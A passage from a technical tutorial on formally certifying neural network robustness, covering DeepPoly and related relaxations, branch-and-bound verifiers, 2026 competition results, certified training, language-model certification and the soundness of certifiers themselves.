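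The difference between DeepPoly and DeepZ is smaller on convolutional networks trained with DiffAI, and DeepPoly is not always ahead. On the MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, the two certifiers tied at 97% for ε = 0.1, DeepZ led by 79% to 78% at 0.2, and DeepPoly led by 43% to 37% at 0.3. DeepPoly was also much slower on this network, taking 50 seconds per image against DeepZ's 5 at ε = 0.1, because each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others and DeepZ exploits this better. On the fully connected networks, DeepPoly was up to seven times faster than DeepZ.

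Singh and colleagues also certified a network against rotations of one MNIST image of a 3. Each pixel could first change by up to 0.001, and then the image could turn by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. DeepPoly failed on a single box around all the resulting images because the box also contained too many images that no rotation produces. They then split the angles into 220 ranges of half a degree, computed a tight box for each range by dividing it into 300 smaller pieces, and ran DeepPoly on every box. All 220 runs succeeded, and the proof took about eight minutes.

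Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) describe DeepPoly as one of the most widely used certifiers based on abstract interpretation. Their paper, *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, presents a system that turns a short description of a certifier into efficient code. They used it to try out new designs, including SkipPoly, which matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks they tested and was at least as fast on half of them.

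### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

DeepZ, DeepPoly and α-CROWN all give an upper bound of 3 for the example's ReLU sum, whose true maximum is 2. They share this limitation because each method encloses the graph of every ReLU separately, in a convex shape defined in terms of that neuron's pre-activation.

A convex shape that contains two points also contains the line segment between them. The graph of each ReLU in the example includes (−2, 0) and (2, 2), so any convex shape around it must also contain (1, 1.5), which lies three quarters of the way from the first point to the second. At the input d1 = 1, d2 = 0, both pre-activations are 1 and both real outputs are 1. But the relaxation allows each output to be 1.5, for a sum of 3. No choice of convex shapes can rule this out as long as the certifier treats the neurons separately over the range [−2, 2], which can't be tightened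 because it is already exact.

Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They show that it also applies to certifiers that work on the dual of the optimisation problem, a companion problem whose solutions give lower bounds on the original. For the usual activation functions, the best bound from the dual equals the best bound from relaxing each neuron separately.

The barrier might still have mattered little in practice if existing certifiers had fallen far short of it. To measure the gap, Salman and colleagues computed the best possible single-neuron bound for real networks, using the full triangle for every ReLU and the tightest numerical ranges that the relaxation allows. They had to solve a separate optimisation problem for each bound on each neuron, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

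The table gives some of their results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, so the attack gives a lower bound on it and the certifiers give upper bounds. The exact solver was limited to an hour per image.

| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Best single-neuron bound | Fast single-neuron bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
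| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against a relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first two rows, the computation lowered the upper bound by about ten points but left it more than 45 points above the attack's result. The exact solver often ran out of time on these networks, so their true errors are unknown, but they are at most 48.67% and 34.37% respectively. The best single-neuron bounds are well above both figures. The network in the last row was trained with a certifier's relaxation in mind, and the gap almost disappears. Salman and colleagues therefore regard the barrier as a problem for some uses and not others. It matters most when certifying a network that was trained without certification in mind.

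One way past it is to shrink the ranges. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) does this by assuming that a counterexample exists and working out where it would have to be. In the example with c = 2.5, a counterexample needs a ReLU sum of at least 2.5. DeepPoly has shown that the sum is at most d1 + 2, so d1 must be at least 0.5. With d1 in [0.5, 1], both pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 2] and the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4. Back-substitution now bounds the sum by 1.6·d1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This is less than 2.5, so no counterexample exists and the prediction is certified. The paper demonstrates the method on a similar two-input network, where DeepPoly's first bound is also −0.5 and the second run raises it to 0.25. Branch and bound shrinks the ranges more systematically by splitting the region or the neurons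 into cases.

Another way is to bound each neuron's output using all the values that feed into it, rather than only its pre-activation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this while still relaxing one neuron at a time. For the first ReLU, y1 ≤ 1 + d2 holds everywhere in the square, since d1 is at most 1 and 1 + d2 is never negative. Similarly, y2 ≤ 1 − d2. Adding the two gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2, the exact answer. The barrier therefore applies only to single-neuron relaxations that use just the pre-activation.

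### Bounding several neurons together

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) overcomes the barrier by relaxing small groups of ReLUs jointly. Its method, kPoly, records how the inputs of the ReLUs in a group depend on each other.

In the example, z1 + z2 = 2·d1 and z1 − z2 = 2·d2, so both z1 + z2 and z1 − z2 lie between −2 and 2. The possible pairs (z1, z2) fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Splitting the diamond by the signs of z1 and z2 gives four cases, and in each one both ReLUs are affine:

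- If both are positive, y1 + y2 = z1 + z2, which is at most 2.
- If only z1 is positive, the sum is z1, which is at most 2.
- If only z2 is positive, the sum is z2, which is at most 2.
- If neither is positive, the sum is 0.

So y1 + y2 ≤ 2 holds throughout, and the certifier can add this inequality to its relaxation. With c = 2.5, the bound on the margin is now 0.5, so the certifier can verify a prediction that DeepPoly could not.

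This result depends on the diamond. If the certifier analyzed both neurons together but let (z1, z2) range over the whole square from −2 to 2, the best convex shape would just combine the two separate ones, and the bound would be 3 again. A joint relaxation therefore needs good information about the group's inputs and a way to handle the cases. Two neurons have up to four cases and k neurons have up to 2^k, so doing this for an entire layer is infeasible.

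kPoly computes the smallest convex shape around each group exactly, and this limits the size and number of groups. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, replace the exact computation with a faster approximation that is still sound. Their certifier forms many overlapping groups, usually of three to five neurons. To describe the inputs of a group, it bounds every sum and difference of the pre-activations in it, which takes 3^k − 1 inequalities, or 8 for a pair and 26 for a group of three. For the example, these 8 inequalities describe the diamond exactly. PRIMA then splits this shape by sign, bounds the activations in each piece, and combines the pieces.

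The approximation lets PRIMA process up to 100 times as many groups. Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA certified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks. They also used it to compute precise bounds within minutes for a self-driving network that has over 100,000 neurons and outputs a number instead of a class.

It is less clear how much joint relaxation helps on networks already trained to be robust. In its meta-review of the kPoly paper, NeurIPS (2019) objected that the experiments mainly used non-robust networks and that the gain on the only robust MNIST network was marginal. This fits Salman and colleagues' results, in which training against a relaxation left little for a better one to improve.

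In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) try to get most of the benefit of joint bounds from only a few neurons. They first run DeepPoly, then pick two or three unstable neurons in one layer and compute joint bounds for them. To choose these neurons, they adapt a rule that branch-and-bound certifiers use to decide which neuron to split, since both tasks require finding the neurons whose loose bounds most reduce the precision of the analysis. The number of joint bounds rises quickly with the size of the group. Their scheme considers 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

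Shmuel and Katz built the method into Marabou, a certifier that can also split a query into cases when the first bounds are too loose. They tested it on 344 robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of nearly four hours per query. Marabou solved 202 queries when it started from DeepPoly's bounds and 301 when it started from the partial joint bounds. A version that computed joint bounds for almost all unstable neurons solved only 94, because computing them took so long. That version was their own, so its result doesn't measure the performance of PRIMA or kPoly.

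The improvement was uneven. One network with eight layers of 100 neurons accounts for 65 of the 99 additional queries. Marabou solved 33 of its 100 queries with DeepPoly and 98 with partial joint bounds. On another network, both versions solved 18 of 36. On one that combines ReLUs with multiplication and softmax, the slow version solved all 36 queries, compared with 29 for partial joint bounds and 10 for DeepPoly. Many easy queries took longer with the joint bounds, since DeepPoly's bounds were already good enough for Marabou to finish quickly.

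## Exact answers, current reach and trust in the proof

The relaxations described so far are fast, but they can fail to certify a prediction that holds. For a ReLU network, there is always an exact alternative. A certifier can fix each unstable neuron as either passing its input on or outputting zero. The network is then affine, and linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear function under linear constraints, finds the smallest margin for that case. A certifier that works through every case is complete, but the number of cases doubles with each unstable neuron, so 300 of them produce more than 10^90 cases.

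### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Searching for a counterexample is a problem of this kind. NP-completeness means that a proposed solution is easy to check, here by running the network on it, and that an efficient algorithm for this problem would give efficient algorithms for every other problem in the class NP. No one has found such an algorithm.

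The proof starts from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause is true. With a small rearrangement, the construction becomes a certification query. The network gets one input per variable, ranging from 0 for false to 1 for true, and its margin is a sum of two kinds of term:

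- Each clause contributes ReLU(1 − s), where s adds up the clause's three entries and "not r" counts as 1 − r. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this term is 0 for a true clause and 1 for a false one.
- Each variable x contributes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which equals the smaller of x and 1 − x. This is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

None of these terms can be negative, so the margin reaches 0 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A margin of 0 is a tie, which counts as a failure. At the centre of the box, where all inputs are 0.5, the margin is half the number of variables, so the network makes a definite prediction. That prediction holds over the whole box exactly when the formula has no solution. A certifier that always answered such queries quickly would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

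The variable terms above differ from those in the original proof, which contains an error that is easy to fix and doesn't invalidate the theorem. Katz and colleagues use ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. Every x from 0 to 1 meets that requirement, including 0.5, so it doesn't force a choice between true and false.

Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample, since it is a single input. A proof that none exists may have to cover an exponential number of cases, and no one knows a general way to shorten it.

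This is a worst-case result, and real networks are often much easier. Katz and colleagues tested their certifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs. It lets some ReLUs temporarily have the wrong output, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when needed. The depth of nested splits always stayed well below 300. Larger regions were still much harder. For one input, Reluplex proved in 6 seconds that the advice stays the same within a radius of 0.01, but it took about four hours at a radius of 0.1.

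### The mixed-integer encoding and RefineZono

Another exact method is to hand the network to a general solver for mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Affine layers are already linear. For an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output y, the encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

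If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The encoding is therefore exact, so minimising the margin under these constraints gives its true minimum.

Solvers usually begin by letting the variable a take any value between 0 and 1. The four inequalities then describe the triangle around the ReLU's graph, with the same upper line as in DeepPoly. In the running example with c = 2.5, this first step gives a margin bound of −0.5, and the solver has to try values of a to improve it. Tighter bounds l and u make the triangles smaller and leave fewer neurons unstable, and a stable neuron doesn't need a variable a.

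*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) combines this encoding with zonotopes in a certifier called RefineZono. RefineZono runs DeepZ through the network and pauses after some layers to tighten the ranges of selected neurons. In the early layers it uses the mixed-integer encoding with a time limit. Deeper in the network this becomes too slow, so it uses the triangle relaxation and an ordinary linear program, and it can use DeepZ alone for the last layers. A solver that runs out of time still returns a valid bound, so the time limit can't make the result unsound.

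In the worked example for RefineZono, DeepZ alone gives a lower bound of 1.65 on the winning score and an upper bound of 3.6 on the other, which isn't enough to certify the prediction. RefineZono raises the lower bounds of two neurons in the second layer, which narrows the later ranges. The winning score is then at least 3.25 and the other at most 3, so the prediction is certified.

The table shows some of their results as percentages of the correctly classified images. The first, second and fourth networks had no special training, and the third was trained with DiffAI.

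| Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono | RefineZono's time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 610 neurons | 0.02 | 31% | 47% | 67% | 194 s |
| MNIST, 1,810 neurons | 0.015 | 12% | 30% | 38% | 826 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 neurons | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 80% | 193 s |
| CIFAR-10, 610 neurons | 0.0012 | 31% | 46% | 46% | 765 s |

RefineZono beat DeepPoly on six of the ten networks in the full comparison and matched it on the other four. DeepPoly took under a second per image on the three smaller networks, so the extra proofs took much more computing time.

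RefineZono can also run as a complete certifier by encoding the whole network when DeepZ fails. On an MNIST network with 160 neurons at ε = 0.03, all the complete methods certified the same 85% of the images, as complete methods should. The average time was 28 seconds when the ranges came from DeepZ, 35 seconds when they came from linear programs, and 123 seconds when they came from intervals. Intervals are quick to compute, but the solver then takes much longer.

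### Branch and bound

Most of the best complete certifiers now use branch and bound. They compute a quick lower bound on the margin and stop if it is above zero. Otherwise they split the query into two cases, usually by choosing an unstable ReLU and assuming its input is at most zero in one case and at least zero in the other. They then bound each case and split again where the bound is still too low. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that Reluplex also fits this description, although Reluplex does not prioritize the most promising case.

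In the running example, c = 2.5 and both inputs range over [−1, 1]. DeepPoly's bound on the margin is −0.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. The first split is on the sign of d1 + d2, the input to the first ReLU.

| Case | Upper bound on the ReLU sum | Largest value | Margin bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | d1 + 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| d1 + d2 ≤ 0 | (d1 − d2)/2 + 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| d1 + d2 ≥ 0 | 1.5·d1 + 0.5·d2 + 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
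| d1 + d2 ≥ 0 and d1 − d2 ≤ 0 | d1 + d2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| d1 + d2 ≥ 0 and d1 − d2 ≥ 0 | 2·d1 | 2 | 0.5 |

When d1 + d2 ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs zero and only the second needs a relaxation. The bound rises to 0.5, which certifies this case. When d1 + d2 ≥ 0, the first ReLU passes its input through unchanged, but the relaxation of the second is still too loose, and the bound stays at −0.5. Splitting the second ReLU removes the last relaxation, and both resulting cases have a bound of 0.5. The prediction is therefore certified with three cases instead of the four that full enumeration would need. In a large network, a single early bound can certify a case that contains millions of smaller ones.

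The table's bounds come from maximising over the whole square, which is enough there, but in general a certifier has to use the condition that defines each case. For example, the margin ReLU(z) − z/2 + 0.5 from the discussion of slopes, now with z = d1 + d2, equals z/2 + 0.5 in the case z ≥ 0, so it is never below 0.5 in that case. A certifier that minimises z/2 + 0.5 over the whole square gets −0.5 at the point (−1, −1), where z is negative and the case doesn't apply. Solving a linear program with the constraint z ≥ 0 would exclude that point, but this approach is slow when there are thousands of cases.

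β-CROWN handles the condition inside bound propagation. In this example, it subtracts β·z from the margin, where β is zero or more. Since z is not negative in this case, the subtraction can only lower the value, so the bound stays sound for every β. With β = 0.5 the expression becomes the constant 0.5, the exact answer. The certifier tunes the β values by gradient steps, along with the slopes of α-CROWN, and the combined tool is called α,β-CROWN. In a tutorial on the tool, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of cases at once. They also describe splitting the input box itself, which suits networks with few inputs.

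Another improvement is to add cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that remove impossible points from the relaxation without removing any real counterexample. The inequality y1 + y2 ≤ 2 from the section on joint relaxations is a cutting plane for the running example, and adding it at the start gives a bound of 0.5 with no split. α,β-CROWN also derives cutting planes from its own search. If it has proved that no counterexample exists with neurons 3 and 8 both active, any remaining counterexample must satisfy a3 + a8 ≤ 1, where a3 and a8 are the neurons' 0-or-1 variables in the mixed-integer encoding. This inequality can help close cases elsewhere in the search.

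The choice of neuron to split makes a large difference, because a useless split leaves two cases that are each as hard as the original. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, spend extra time on this choice near the start of the search, where a poor split does the most harm. They try each candidate split, then a further split below it, and measure the progress. One of their scores is pq/(p + q + 1), where p and q are the numbers of other neurons that become stable in the two cases. Nine and one give a score of about 0.8, while five and five give about 2.3, so splits that help in both cases score higher. With this method added, Marabou and α,β-CROWN solved up to 57% more instances.

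### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition mentioned earlier, best shows what certifiers can do. Its main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scored 0. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100.

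The correct answer is usually unknown in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to provide the input, and the organisers run the network on it to check.

The table gives results from Ladner and colleagues for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline. SuperSimple runs a standard attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, with no splitting.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled | Penalties |
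|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. A standard attack is therefore nearly enough to find most of the failures in these benchmarks, and the years of work on complete certifiers have mainly increased the number of proofs.

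Vibecheck was new in 2026. Wehbe and Bak built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and adjustable slopes, with its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. It received no penalties and finished within 2% of the total for α,β-CROWN, a tool that builds on a long series of research papers.

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the main track, but this doesn't mean that it can certify 94% of predictions in general. Almost a third of the instances come from the safeNLP benchmark, whose networks have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Benchmark designers also pick their instances, often by removing the easy ones. On 60 queries about recent image classifiers, chosen to include 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, it settled 38 and Vibecheck 33. On a set of traffic-sign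 networks that use only the signs of their internal values, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples in 45 instances, and no tool proved anything.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances, but some of these let only a single pixel change, which leaves most neurons stable. The Relusplitter benchmark uses networks rewritten to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function. PyRAT settled 94 of the benchmark's 120 instances, although α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them.

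Verifiers have become much faster on older problems. The ACAS Xu properties originally took between seconds and days to verify, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

### Training networks that are easy to certify

Besides improving the certifier, one can train the network to be easier to certify. Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on altered images found by an attack, which makes attacks harder but leaves the network difficult to certify. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst loss in the whole perturbation region. If this bound is low enough, it also serves as a certificate.

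Interval bound propagation (IBP) is usually used to compute the bound during training, because it takes little more computation than running the network. It also changes what the network learns. In the running example, the score of class B is ReLU(d1 + d2) + ReLU(d1 − d2). Its true maximum on the square is 2, but IBP gives an upper bound of 4. ReLU(2·d1) has the same maximum, and IBP gives exactly 2. Training against the IBP bound therefore penalises the first function more, although it is no less robust. This pushes the network towards weights for which the intervals are accurate, and the network loses some functions that would have helped it classify ordinary images.

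The classifiers in the competition's certified-training benchmark use a compromise called MTL-IBP. Its loss is a weighted average of the loss on attacked images and the interval bound on the worst loss. A small weight on the interval bound gives the network more freedom, but then intervals are usually too loose to certify it after training, and a complete certifier has to do the rest. The table adds four more networks from Ladner and colleagues to the two CIFAR-10 networks compared earlier. α,β-CROWN again had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images:

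| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

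TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, which is small compared with current image models.

These are among the best certified networks of their kind, but they are less accurate on unaltered images. The undefended CIFAR-10 network in PRBench classified 94.85% of them correctly, compared with 83.54% for the CNN-7 trained for ε = 2/255 and less than 60% for the one trained for 8/255. The larger radius causes fewer timeouts, probably because training for it relies more heavily on the interval bound. In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, using about 35 days of computing without producing an answer.

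### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to certify than the networks above. In a transformer's attention layers, each position takes a weighted average of values from other positions. The weights come from a softmax over products of two vectors that both depend on the input. The certifier therefore has to bound products of varying quantities, which are not affine even after every ReLU has been split.

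The bounds can be loose even for a product of two numbers. Let p and q each range over [−1, 1]. At p = q = 0 the product is 0, but the tightest convex shape around the graph of pq allows any value from −1 to 1 there. Splitting the ranges of p and q makes the shape tighter. α,β-CROWN uses such splitting for general nonlinear functions, but no finite number of splits makes the relaxation exact.

The competition's transformer benchmark uses two image classifiers with two or three layers and about 70,000 weights each. Their designers deliberately made them narrow and shallow and replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler component. Their standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is around 60%. At ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances.

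Researchers have started to apply these methods to language models, mostly small ones. The perturbation region usually surrounds the embeddings of the input's tokens (words or parts of words). *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the outputs of BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million weights, on inputs of eight tokens. It then extends the method to GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million weights, and checks whether the most likely next token stays the same.

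GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, too many to bound one by one with this method. The analysis therefore bounds the top 20 directly and rules out the rest using a limit on how fast the scores can change. That limit rests partly on a measured value, which the researchers double for safety. Doubling it may well be enough in practice, but doesn't prove that the limit holds, so the GPT-2 result is not a certificate in the sense used here.

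*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) includes an early experiment on models that predict text one character at a time. It perturbs a single character's embedding in 16 randomly chosen directions and measures how large the change can be before a later prediction might differ. For a Mamba model, the faster analysis certified radii of 0.024 to 0.057 when the character was 1,024 steps before the prediction. A more precise zonotope analysis certified radii of 0.060 to 0.080, but its median running time was 1,661 seconds, compared with about 280 for the faster one. The comparison used only six documents per training run.

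Two other projects use zonotopes for language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA, one of the competition's tools, and notes that certifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. In 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen, who also work on NeuralSAT, proposed ZonoGPT, a way to represent sets of values for large GPT models.

These results are far from a certificate for a current chatbot, and scale is only part of the reason. Rewriting a prompt replaces whole words, which can move the embeddings much further than these radii, and a chatbot's answer is a long text instead of a single class. For large image classifiers, an alternative is randomised smoothing, which certifies a modified version of the network without analysing its layers.

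### What can make a proof wrong

A sound method can still produce a false certificate if the software does not carry it out exactly. The proofs behind DeepPoly and branch and bound hold for exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers usually round after every operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results.

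Rounding can make a certifier's bounds slightly too high. The network in use also rounds, so it differs slightly from the function in the proof. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) acknowledge that their tool's guarantees, like those of other leading certifiers, hold only up to rounding errors. A certifier can protect its bounds by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but this takes extra work. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

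For most predictions, the rounding error is far smaller than the margin and makes no difference, but it matters when the bound is barely above zero. The competition's 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly in the region, and they settle close cases by running every counterexample on the same fixed software version. This makes the verdict repeatable, but as Ladner and colleagues point out, that software also rounds, and a case very close to the boundary could get a different verdict in another setup.

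Ordinary programming errors are probably a greater danger. Agate, a new tool in 2026, received 955 penalties, and its developer traced many invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT settled 963 safeNLP instances correctly but received 86 penalties, which brought its score on that benchmark to −3,270. The published totals do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples. This matters because users can detect an invalid counterexample immediately by running the network on it, but they cannot tell a false proof from a true one just by looking at it.

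The competition can catch a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample. In the transformer benchmark, ACT returned proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN returned 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all the images that an attack could break, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound certifiers. ACT's extra proofs may be correct, but the competition's results can't confirm them.

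SoundnessBench addresses this problem by planting counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. The organisers therefore know that any proof a certifier reports for such an instance is wrong. SuperSimple's attack found none of the planted counterexamples in 2026. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39, while NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight penalties. α,β-CROWN's only penalty in the main track was also on this benchmark.

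Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks, much like the construction in the NP-completeness proof. SuperSimple received all 14 of its penalties on this benchmark. The instances depend on whether an output reaches a threshold exactly, so rounding may have contributed to them.

Developers can also test the bounds that a certifier computes for neurons inside the network. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every neuron's actual value lies within its bounds. A value outside them proves that something is wrong, but passing the check doesn't prove that the certifier is correct.

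A stronger approach is to prove that the certifier's rules are sound. In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, Singh and colleagues do this with a tool called ProveSound. A developer writes the rules in a small special-purpose language, in which DeepPoly takes about 20 lines. ProveSound then uses an automated solver to check whether any combination of bounds, weights and neuron values could break them. Suppose someone mistypes DeepPoly's upper line for an unstable ReLU as uz/(u − l) instead of u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −1, u = 1 and z = −1, the mistyped line gives −0.5, which is below the ReLU's output of 0. The solver would find a counterexample like this one.

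The rules must work for every network, and there are too many networks to test. ProveSound instead checks the rules on a symbolic network that stands for any part of any network to which a rule could apply. A successful check therefore covers networks with any number of layers. It covers only the mathematics, not the large programs that most people run, which round their results and may contain errors of their own.

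If the certifier outputs its proof for a separate program to check, users don't have to trust the certifier at all. For the running example, the proof would list the three closed cases with a short calculation for each. When both ReLUs are active, for instance, the margin is 2.5 − 2·d1. Since d1 ≤ 1 throughout the region, 2·d1 ≤ 2 and the margin is at least 0.5. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole square and that the arithmetic is right, which it can do with exact fractions. It doesn't need to implement slopes, cutting planes or the certifier's method for choosing splits, so it is far simpler than the certifier and much easier to get right.

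Katz and colleagues listed checkable proofs as future work in 2017, and several groups have since built certifiers that produce them. The main obstacle is the size of the proofs, because each needs an entry for every closed case and a hard query can have millions. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. In 2026 a tool could still earn 10 points by reporting that a property holds without supplying a proof.

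## What probabilistic robustness measures

A certifier returns no certificate whether a prediction fails at one point of the perturbation region or at half of its points. Webb and colleagues proposed measuring the violation probability instead, which distinguishes these two cases. They wanted such a measure because many useful networks have some counterexamples or are too large to verify.

### The violation probability

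Let p(d) be the density of a perturbation distribution, and let m(x + d) be the margin of the original class after the perturbation d. The violation probability is

V(p) = ∫ 1[m(x + d) ≤ 0] p(d) dd.

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 where the prediction fails and 0 where it holds, so the integral is the total probability of the failing perturbations. Ties count as failures, as they do for certifiers. Probabilistic robustness is 1 − V(p), the long-run share of independent draws from p that leave the prediction unchanged. If p is uniform over the region, V(p) is the fraction of the region's volume where the prediction fails.

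Webb and colleagues put no restriction on the network, since they only need to run it. The failure can also be something other than a changed label, such as unsafe steering advice from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

For the example network, V can be worked out exactly. The margin is c − s, where s is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so a perturbation fails when s ≥ c. On the square with r = 1 and 0 < c ≤ 2, the failing area has two parts:

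- Where d1 ≥ |d2|, the sum is 2·d1, so failure means d1 ≥ c/2. For each such d1, d2 ranges over an interval of length 2·d1. Integrating this length from c/2 to 1 gives an area of 1 − c²/4.
- Where |d2| > |d1|, the sum is d1 + |d2|, so failure means d1 ≥ c − |d2|. For each |d2| between c/2 and 1, d1 ranges over an interval of length 2|d2| − c. Integrating this and doubling it to cover both signs of d2 gives 2 − 2c + c²/2.

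Where d1 ≤ −|d2|, the sum is 0 and no point fails. The total failing area is 3 − 2c + c²/4, and the whole square has area 4. With c = 1.99 the failing area is about 0.01, so the violation probability under uniform noise is about 0.25%. The failures form a thin strip along the side d1 = 1, which is 0.005 wide for almost all its length and widens to 0.01 at the corners.

### The distribution is part of the claim

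The same network, with the same c = 1.99 and the same square, has very different violation probabilities under other distributions:

| Perturbation distribution | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| Uniform over the square with r = 1 | 0.25% |
| Independent entries, density falling linearly from 1 at zero to 0 at ±1 | 0.00125% |
| Uniform over the smaller square with r = 0.9 | 0 |
| All weight on the side d1 = 1 | 100% |

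No draw can fail in the third row, where s is at most 1.8, and every draw fails in the last row, where s is always 2. A distribution that draws from the side with probability t and from the smaller square otherwise has a violation probability of t, so the violation probability can be anything from 0 to 1. A figure such as "99.75% robust" therefore means little unless the distribution is also stated.

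The choice also matters for real networks. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, trained CIFAR-10 networks in four ways and measured their test accuracy under uniform noise of two sizes. In the paper's rescaled units, a radius of 0.157 is roughly 8/255 of the brightness range.

| Training | No noise | Noise, radius 0.157 | Noise, radius 0.5 | Attack, radius 0.157 |
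|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| With noise, radius 0.157 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| With noise, radius 0.5 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| On attacked images | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

Under the weaker noise, the ordinary network is slightly more accurate than the one trained on attacked images, but under the stronger noise it is 28.5 points less accurate. Which of the two looks more robust therefore depends on the noise radius.

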